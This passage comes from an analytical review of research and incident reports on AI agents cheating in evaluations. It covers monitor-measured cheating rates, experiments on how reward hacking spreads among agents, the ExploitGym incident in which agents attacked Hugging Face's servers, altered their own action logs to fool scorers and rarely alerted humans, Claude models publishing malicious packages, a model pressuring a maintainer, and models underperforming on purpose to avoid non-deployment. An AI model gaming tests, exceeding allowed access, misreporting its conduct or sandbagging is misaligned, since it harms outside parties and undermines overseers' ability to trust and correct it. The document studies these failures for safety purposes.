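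Roth and colleagues looked for repeated use of shortcuts as a sign of intent. They planted shortcuts, such as a file containing the answer, around simple text games and automatically recorded each use. Models generally cheated more as the games got harder. When they played ten games of Wordle in a row, they often took several games to discover the shortcut, but after using it once they nearly always used it again. Forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

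Repetition suggests that a model is using the shortcut on purpose, but it doesn't establish that the model thinks the shortcut is wrong, because a model that believed the shortcut was permitted would also return to it. The standard instructions did not prohibit reading other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open one out of curiosity. Their runs with an explicit prohibition are better evidence of knowing misuse.

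### Skill and the rate of cheating

If understanding a system better naturally led models to game it, the strongest models would cheat most. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in July 2026 on cybersecurity tasks in which a model breaks into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, but must stay within a set scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that the task should not permit. A model can therefore use the same technical skill to solve the task correctly, by attacking the target, or to cheat, by attacking the machine running the test.

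An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates below. For comparison, the table also shows how many exploits four of the models completed in Wang and colleagues' main ExploitGym experiment.

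| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | ExploitGym successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | not in that experiment |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 157 |

Mythos Preview was the best at writing exploits and cheated least often. Differences between models from the same company are small enough to be due to chance, but the three OpenAI models had an average cheating rate of 12.7%, compared with 8.5% for the two Anthropic models. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and concluded that training details, including alignment training, substantially affect how often a model cheats.

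The results are similar in the games that Roth and colleagues used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won 58% and 57% of games without cheating, but Sonnet cheated in 10% of its series of games and GLM in 26%. Across all twelve models in their ranking, the correlation between honest wins and cheating works out at about 0.33. Without the weakest player, Gemma 4, it falls to 0.08.

These results count against the idea that more skill means more gaming, but they don't show that skill is irrelevant. Reasoning training raised both ability and gaming in the pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared. It may increase gaming by rewarding shortcuts as well as by teaching skills, and later alignment training can reduce gaming again. Skill helps a model find shortcuts, but it also makes the model less dependent on them, as in the logic puzzles of Helff and colleagues.

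AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. If stronger models cheat more subtly and the monitor misses more of their attempts, the true rates could rise with capability while the measured rates stay flat. Even if the true rates don't rise, the cheating can become more harmful, because a stronger model can do more damage each time.

Rates from different institutes are hard to compare because the institutes define cheating differently. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the test implements it. They counted only solutions that succeeded because of cheating, and found it in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of the records they searched, depending on the benchmark and the kind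 of cheating. The highest figure came from cybersecurity tasks where models crashed the target system instead of using the intended flaw. Neither institute's definition requires the model to know that it is cheating.

### Asking the model afterwards

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts the monitor had found, and they described their conduct as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was permitted. AISI concedes that some of these answers may reflect a real misunderstanding.

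This differs from o3's answer to METR, but the two results don't show how models have changed, because the models, tasks and questions were all different. A question about whether conduct matched the user's wishes calls for a judgement about what the user wanted, rather than about the rules, as a question about prohibited actions does.

Neither an admission nor a denial is good evidence of what the model knew when it acted. When asked about an earlier action, the model reads the record and judges it afresh. It may see a problem it had not considered, particularly if the question hints at one, or defend something it had recognised as cheating. Suppose a model knew it was cheating in half of its cheating runs, and later calls its conduct wrong in 80% of the runs where it knew and 60% of the runs where it didn't. An admission then raises the probability that it knew from 50% to only 57%, and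 a denial lowers it to 33%. Researchers need both rates to interpret the answers, and they can estimate them only if they have another way to tell in which runs the model knew.

Models can also systematically misdescribe their own behaviour, as did the small Qwen model that Hu and colleagues trained. Training can make self-reports more honest, but a denial from a model without that training could reflect ignorance, self-justification or concealment.

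The chain of thought is better evidence because the model writes it before or during the action, but it is often missing. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the cheating action in 87% of cases, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In all these cases, the model may still have considered the rules without writing that down.

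Where a model's reasoning does address the rules, it can settle whether the model knew that a particular shortcut was unintended. AISI found models that considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether one action would break the rules and then chose a different prohibited one. These models had considered the intention and had not simply misread it. Such cases confirm that models sometimes cheat knowingly, but AISI's results do not show what share of all cheating is done knowingly.

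### After a cheat is accepted

A more reliable method is to keep the model and its instructions the same, change what it sees, and measure what it does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The programming problems came from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which one test is wrong, so every correct program fails it. The instructions told every agent not to tailor its program to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could therefore pass the faulty test only by disobeying its instructions.

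Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid gave every agent the same written rule and did not retrain the model.

The record could have shown agents how to cheat, implied that cheating was allowed, or both. To test the effect of seeing a method alone, Vaid showed solitary agents a working cheat without saying where it came from. The number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. In another experiment, agents saw no cheat, only a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Those 30 needed no demonstration, but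 the result doesn't show whether the other 38 could have worked out a cheat without help.

That sentence describes the enforced rule, so the agent may read it as permission or may simply learn from it what will be rewarded. Changing only the label on an identical cheat better separates the effect of seeing the method from the effect of the verdict. Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat labelled as accepted than one whose label was rejected, reversed or missing. When a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the cheat, so permission cannot be the whole explanation, and seeing working code evidently mattered too.

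Ignorance of the flaw or the rule is an even weaker explanation for the cheating. In one experiment, an honest agent posted a warning that named both the faulty test and the rule. After this warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, and 82% did when it was labelled "accepted". Both groups had the same information about what the instructions required, but different evidence about whether anyone enforced them.

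Any change in an agent's disposition after it sees an accepted cheat is mostly confined to the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

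The main change was therefore in what the agents knew about how to pass and what the system would accept. The model already tended to act on such information, but tests of agents working alone had largely failed to reveal this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests something similar about real incidents in which agents picked up bad conduct from one another. The agents may have been receptive because the others' conduct helped justify what they were already doing.

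Vaid's results can also be read as a change in the agents' understanding of what was intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, and an agent could treat a team's accepted work in the same way. If the team keeps accepting programs that break the rule, the agent might conclude that nobody meant the rule seriously. Some agents wrote that, judging by past records, the approach seemed acceptable. The label experiments cannot show whether such reasoning is sincere or an excuse.

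The tendency also differs between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had found the flaw and could have copied the cheat. Differences between companies aren't fixed, though. When Hu and colleagues showed models ten examples of gamed code, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, used one gaming method in 85% of its submissions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did.

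## Case reports: when exploiting and gaming occurred in the same run

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each found that AI agents taking cybersecurity tests had attacked real systems outside those tests. The agents broke through security boundaries to pass the tests, so exploitation and specification gaming happened in the same run. Nobody designed these cases as experiments, so their causes are harder to isolate than in Vaid's study. But they show what agents did over hours or days with few limits, and in the largest case investigators had the written reasoning of more than a thousand agents.

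### Tasks that no model had solved

In early July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the test of turning known flaws into exploits, on tens of thousands of agents at once. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased and very persistent research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

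The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

Most of the agents' discussion concerned tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that a model had solved. Difficulty may not be the only reason. The alignment part of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reports that agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked, and an agent with an unsolvable task goes on working after others have finished.

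Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. An agent given such a task was in the same position as the model with three unreadable customer records. The test gave credit only for submitting a secret that was supposed to prove success, so an honest statement that no exploit existed would have received no credit.

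### The right purpose and the wrong scorer

The instructions made the test's purpose clear by telling the agents to use only the specified flaw and warning that any other route would fail. Within hours, some agents had nevertheless worked out the secrets that serve as proof of success, so they had correct answers without having exploited the specified flaws.

They expected the scorer to reject these answers. After gaining internet access, some agents had read the public paper and code for ExploitGym, in which a judge checks how the agent obtained the secret. They inferred that OpenAI's scorer would do the same, but it did not.

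| Version of the requirement | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| What the designers intended | The agent turns the specified flaw into a working exploit |
| What the published scorer checks | The secret is correct, and a judge confirms that the agent used the specified flaw |
| What the agents thought OpenAI's scorer checked | The same as the published scorer |
| What OpenAI's scorer checked | The secret is correct |

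The agents had therefore understood the intended invariant but were wrong about which rule was enforced. OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame"; metagaming means reasoning about how a test or training process works in order to score higher. Many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after obtaining the correct secret, although this did not improve their scores.

The mistake made further attacks look worthwhile. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the scorer checks the route. It would then give itself a 10% chance of passing if it submitted the secret at once, and if it cared only about passing, it would prefer any plan that seemed to offer a better chance. If it knew what OpenAI's scorer checked, it would submit the secret and stop.

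Wijk and colleagues had an AI system analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. It found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 joined mainly because of the scorer. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to copy. The two motives overlapped heavily, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely.

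The same belief affected how the agents treated one another. They thought that just seeing the secret would disqualify them, so some warned newcomers not to look at it. Some that considered themselves disqualified volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs but might teach the others something about the scorer. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained altered entries, apparently all small tests. These agents said they wanted to mislead the automated scorer. They discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read that too.

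These agents found several unknown flaws in outside systems but missed a very simple gap in their own scorer. That mismatch would ordinarily count against a single shared skill, but here it may reflect what the agents could observe more than what they could infer. They could probe the outside systems repeatedly and see what happened, but they could study only the public version of the scorer, and the real one ran after they had finished.

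Stricter scoring alone would not have prevented the attack, since the agents already believed the scorer was strict. If they had known more about what it actually checked, they would have gamed the test more successfully and might not have attacked Hugging Face.

### Practice during training

OpenAI looked for the origins of this behaviour in the research model's training. In one task, an agent had to publish a post that displayed a particular time on a practice website, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, which was off limits although the task had not said so, and changed the time. This met the stated requirement, and the agent received a reward.

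Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. After considering whether this was allowed, it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It too received a reward. In one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over time, and OpenAI reports that this kind of cheating also increased.

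One would expect this if practice at finding gaps in software also helped a model game its tasks, but also if training had simply rewarded both habits or the model had become more capable in general. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed to the later behaviour. Showing how much the rewards mattered would require a second model trained on the same tasks with these openings closed.

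### Recognising the boundary and crossing it

Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that the agents often knew they were cheating. This was unclear at first, and Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that the agents may not have thought of it that way. In a sample of 10 to 30 records, agents repeatedly wrote that their own or other agents' actions were unintended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

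The agents wrote such comments while deciding what to do, so they had not simply misread their instructions.

Knowing that the attack was out of scope rarely stopped agents from joining it. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began took part. A few agents refused. One recognised another agent's activity as malicious and decided to avoid it, and OpenAI quotes others that called the attack unethical.

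Other agents also set limits within the attack. One kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. One of the others vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked complied, although it was working from a computer that agents had broken into. These agents could apply a rule about acceptable conduct to a new situation, but did so very selectively.

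Messages from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then told it to go ahead, and it treated the message as authorisation. The other agent had no authority to give permission, whereas in Vaid's experiments the label "accepted" at least appeared to come from the system that judged the work.

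The investigators searched all roughly 1,300 records for agents that thought about alerting a human. They found between three and six (less than 0.5%), and none of them did alert one. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a human, but did not look for one. Some raised their concerns with the other agents instead.

The agents described flaws to one another well enough for others to reproduce them. A security team needs the same information to confirm a flaw, so the agents could write much of a useful report. This supports the idea that exploiting and reporting draw on some of the same skills. These agents had no obvious recipient for a report, whereas the agents in Vaid's study were told to stop and explain if a task was impossible.

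### Reading 1,300 records in six days

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI defined the period they examined, agreed on seven questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, so they could not test how it would have behaved if it had been told what the scorer checked.

Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have caught it if it had. Its summaries may therefore make the agents look better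 than they were. The counts of agents that refused or considered reporting are also uncertain, because they depend on what Sol identified.

OpenAI selected most of the records by searching for agents that had used the main message board. This worked well for studying the participants, since investigators could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the collection. But an agent that judged its task impossible and stopped without finding the others would not appear in it. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, those that communicated made up no more than 6%. The 90% participation rate describes agents that were already among others that were cheating, and the rate among all agents was far lower.

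### Evidence that the internet was real

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models acted as single agents, without coordination. Each had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. They stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

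The models therefore had to infer an unwritten limit. People who believe that a test has no internet connection do not expect it to affect real companies, and presumably do not want it to. A model could respect that intention only if it noticed that the statement about internet access was false.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that reading and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Between the two statements, its researchers had replayed the runs from various points, changing the evidence shown to the model to see whether its actions changed.

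| Model | How it understood its surroundings | What happened in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Called the internet simulated despite strong evidence that it was real | Continued when the evidence became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete copy, then realised its mistake and stopped | Continued the attack in most replays |
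| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the target was a real company, but assumed it was in scope because it shared the fictional target's name | Attacked significantly less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

Opus 4.7 comes closest to an honest misunderstanding. It knew what it was attacking, and better information about what the testers allowed changed its behaviour. It was still reckless, because it almost never questioned its assumption.

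Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs without the rest of the run, the copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. This suggests that Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly but discounted it while pursuing the task. The full run included a false statement that there was no internet access, which would justify some difference but doesn't explain why the model kept attacking when clearer evidence led it to acknowledge that it might cause real harm. At several points it had noted that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated, so it could finish the task without settling the question.

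This case makes the chain of thought weaker evidence of what a model knows. An agent that writes "this is out of scope" and carries on has shown that it recognised the limit, but one that writes "this is a simulation" may believe it or may be justifying what it was going to do anyway. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic later tested new monitors that rely on the written reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

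### Replaying an attack on a real project

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into a simulated network. The agents had internet access by design, and in 10 of the runs they took actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

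The software developer Simon Willison was not at all surprised by the attacks, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but they don't explain why the models behaved so differently. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. This comparison is shaky because the runs were not independent, since later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online.

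As at OpenAI, some of the tasks appeared to have no legitimate solution. In some runs, a configuration error made it falsely appear that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. A task that appears impossible may therefore encourage such behaviour, but the behaviour can also occur without one.

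AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*). They found that Mythos 5 frequently decided that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies had similar problems, but these were most prominent in Mythos 5.

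The model's answers to direct questions show that it could work out who would be harmed, but not that it was considering this as it attacked. As with Llama-3.1-70B and the word "some", the model did not reliably act on what it could work out.

Anthropic tested newer Claude models in a simulation of its own Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Their behaviour on a real system might be better or worse than these rates suggest. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence even when a model states that it is being tested.

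### Safeguards and missing comparisons

All three organisations had switched off protections that released models normally have, to measure the models' full hacking ability. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behaviour. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its standard product setup and instructions reduced a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym by more than 99%.

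Reliable overall rates also can't be calculated from these incidents. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Dividing seven runs by 481 million would give a meaningless figure, because the first stage of the search found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million records, and most models in the rest had no opportunity to attack anyone on the internet.

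None of the original incidents had a control group. At OpenAI, an agent's task, the time it had and the messages it read all varied together, so nobody can say how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face if their tasks had been solvable. A controlled experiment could give agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the environment and tell only half of them what the scorer checks. If agents attacked because they misunderstood the scorer, the informed half should submit their answers and stop. Giving some agents in each half a clear way to declare a task impossible would show how many kept trying because they saw no other way to finish.

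Replays come closest to such a test, because researchers can change one piece of evidence while holding the model and most of the run constant. But they start from a run in which the model had already attacked, or from a scenario built to resemble one. OpenAI's test of its standard setup recorded whether models attacked, but not whether they still noticed the openings they left alone. It therefore shows that instructions can greatly reduce the use of openings, but not how instructions affect the ability to find them.

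## Can the skill be directed toward reporting flaws?

Investigators who searched the records of about 1,300 agents after the Hugging Face attack found no agent that had alerted a human. In the same year, companies used AI models to find thousands of software flaws and reported them to the developers. Models can therefore help with reporting when someone gives them that job. It is harder to get a report from a model that could raise its score by using a flaw in its own test, or from one that has already used a flaw.

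### Reporting as the assigned task

Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches software for unknown security flaws. The US defence research agency DARPA organised the AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems competed to find and repair them. Anthropic has used Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to search open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic publishes a running count of the results. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

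| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The security firms try to reproduce each finding they receive and write a report for the maintainers if it is real. They confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this check, so some of those may be false alarms.

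The 94% also includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because they never meant the project to defend against that kind of attack. In such cases the model has correctly described what the code does, but the maintainers don't regard it as a breach of what they meant to guarantee.

Models also have difficulty judging how severe a flaw is. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports results from May for 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that 1,587 were real but that only 1,094 were that severe, so the model had overrated about three in ten of the real flaws.

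Fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them. By November, as far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws it had reported. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they were short of time and already flooded with poor AI-generated bug reports. Companies that own their code can move faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

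After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began developing tools that use its own models to regularly test the security of its research systems. It expects the tools to help check that "critical security invariants" hold in practice. Such tests look for gaps between the invariants a system is meant to maintain and the rules it enforces, and the systems tested include the kinds that are supposed to confine OpenAI's models.

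Success at this work does not show that a model will report a flaw that benefits it. A model searching a software library for Anthropic does its job by finding flaws and loses nothing when someone fixes them, whereas a model that reports a broken scorer may give up its only chance of passing. Mythos Preview, for example, found flaws for Anthropic to disclose but also sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

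People also make most decisions about reporting in these projects. The model supplies a possible flaw, then Anthropic or a security firm decides whether to tell the maintainers. Nobody can tell from the resulting list whether the model found other flaws and left them out. A model has no obvious reason to hide a flaw in a stranger's software library, but it might have a reason to hide one in its own sandbox.

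### A way to stop and flag the problem

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested models that could gain from exploiting a flaw. They changed the tests in two existing sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer for a particular input was 2, but the altered test required 3. They told the models to follow the instructions if the tests conflicted with them, so a model could pass only by cheating.

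The benchmark has 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter programming puzzles. Each comes in two versions, one with a single altered answer and one with an added test that contradicts an existing test. On the project tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, o3 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 50%.

These models already had instructions to stop and explain if a test was wrong. But stopping did not end the task, because the software running the test marked their submission as failed and required them to continue for a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then added a phrase that a model could submit to ask for human help, which ended the run immediately. Cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Opus 4.1.

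GPT-5 had therefore probably recognised many of the contradictions it would otherwise have exploited. The exit may have worked because it made the request for a report more credible, or because it ended runs before repeated failures led the model to cheat. Repeated failure is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all the models only from 33% to 38%.

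The wording of the instructions mattered most on the short puzzles, where GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a looser instruction and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. With the same strict instruction, o3 cheated 33% of the time. On the project tasks, the strict instruction lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Asking for reports was therefore much less effective in the more realistic setting until the model also had a working way to exit the task.

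Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but it made models worse at ordinary tasks. Models also cannot report flaws in tests they cannot see. Letting models read the tests but not change them preserved their performance on ordinary tasks. This worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop models from writing programs tailored to faulty tests.

These models are now old, and a newer one can behave very differently. In Vaid's experiments with tasks from the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 always reported the faulty test when it could have copied an accepted cheat. Those experiments used different instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

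OpenAI lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes of the Hugging Face attack. Giving an agent a way to raise a warning also requires someone who understands the warning to receive it. One of OpenAI's internal teams noticed an agent using the unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. They could also have missed the significance of a report from an agent.

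### What a report should earn

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the use of scorers that judge how a model completes a task as well as whether it succeeds. These scorers reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. How well this works depends largely on whether the scorers can tell a correct report from a false one.

The table of customer records shows why. Three of its 100 records are unreadable, and the original scorer gives no credit for reporting them. Suppose the scorer gives one point for each complete row. Some readable records are messy, so an honest attempt to copy a readable record leaves the row incomplete 5% of the time and scores 0.95 points on average. A record the model invents always looks complete. The table below gives the average score per record under three rules for scoring reports.

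| What the model does | Reports earn nothing | Every report earns 1 | Reports earn 1, with a tenth of all rows checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents an unreadable record | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reports an unreadable record | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries to copy a readable record | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Falsely reports a readable record | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

When reports earn nothing, the model loses a full point each time it reports that a record is unreadable. Giving one point for every report removes that loss, but a false report then earns more than honest work.

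No choice of score for a report prevents both invented contents and false reports. If a report scores less than 1, inventing the contents of an unreadable record scores higher than reporting it. If a report scores more than 0.95, falsely reporting a readable record scores higher than trying to copy it. The scorer therefore needs some information about which records are really unreadable.

In the last column, someone compares a random tenth of the rows with their sources and gives no points for any invented entries or false reports they find. The best response is now a true report if the record is unreadable and honest work if it is readable. But the margin is small enough that if the model could copy a particularly messy record only 80% of the time, a false report would again score higher, at 0.9 points against 0.8.

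To prevent this, the share of reports that someone checks must be larger than the honest failure rate. For a task that the model solves one time in ten, that means checking more than 90% of reports. A penalty for false reports would reduce the number of checks needed, but it could discourage a model from reporting when it is only fairly sure something is wrong.

The incentive to report a nonexistent problem is therefore strongest on the hardest tasks, which are often also the hardest to check. For example, many of ExploitGym's tasks are probably impossible, but nobody knows exactly which ones, so a scorer could not reliably distinguish a model that correctly declares a task impossible from one that gives up too soon. ImpossibleBench avoids this difficulty by deliberately breaking the tests.

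False reports also take up people's time. Under OpenAI's new rules for its monitoring system, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Frequent false alarms would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

In August, OpenAI was already building many of its alignment changes into its next models. GPT-6 Astra, released the following month, showed restraint in OpenAI's later tests, but those tests did not measure whether it reported the flaws it noticed.

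### Confessions with a separate reward

A model that admits to cheating gives its developers a reason to take away what it gained, so researchers who train models to admit cheating have mostly tried to remove that penalty. Admissions are useful because outside monitors miss a lot of cheating. On the ImpossibleBench project tasks, models that read other models' records caught only 42% to 65% of it.

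OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one method. A model answers the user as usual, then receives a further instruction to write a confession, a separate report on how well the answer followed the model's instructions. In the confession, the model lists everything the answer should have achieved, including unstated requirements, then assesses whether it did and notes any uncertainties.

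Another model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it gained by cheating and earns more by admitting it.

Confessing draws on the ability to infer what a system is meant to guarantee, because a model cannot confess to breaking a requirement it never recognised. OpenAI found that almost all failures to confess came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake.

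OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all its answers. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of its answers, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

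The confession scorer can also have flaws. To test the effect of such flaws, OpenAI used a weak model to score both answers and confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The scorer was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The scorer accepted more and more faulty answers, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end of training, the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

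*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the model's choices. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of passing a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating. Cheating is then the better way to earn the main reward. But the model doesn't have to solve the task to write the confession. It can admit what it did and point to the evidence. If the scorer accepts a true admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average.

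This argument holds only as long as false denials fail more often than true admissions. To catch a false denial, the scorer must find the cheating, which the main scorer failed to do. A capable model might also admit to a trivial fault and leave out a serious one. If the scorer accepted these partial confessions 95% of the time and full ones 90%, training would encourage the omission. The letter-writing experiment cannot settle this, because a wrong word count is easy to verify once the model points it out.

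Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made a model that had misbehaved more likely to state clearly that it had failed a particular objective. It made little difference when the model had behaved well, because those confessions were already mostly accurate.

The results got worse on one test, which told models that they would not be deployed if they scored above 50%. Some models deliberately gave wrong answers to stay within the limit. In most of the confessions that counted as failures after training, the model admitted that its answers were wrong but not that it had been trying to stay within the limit. A developer reading such a confession would learn about the errors but might attribute them to a lack of ability.

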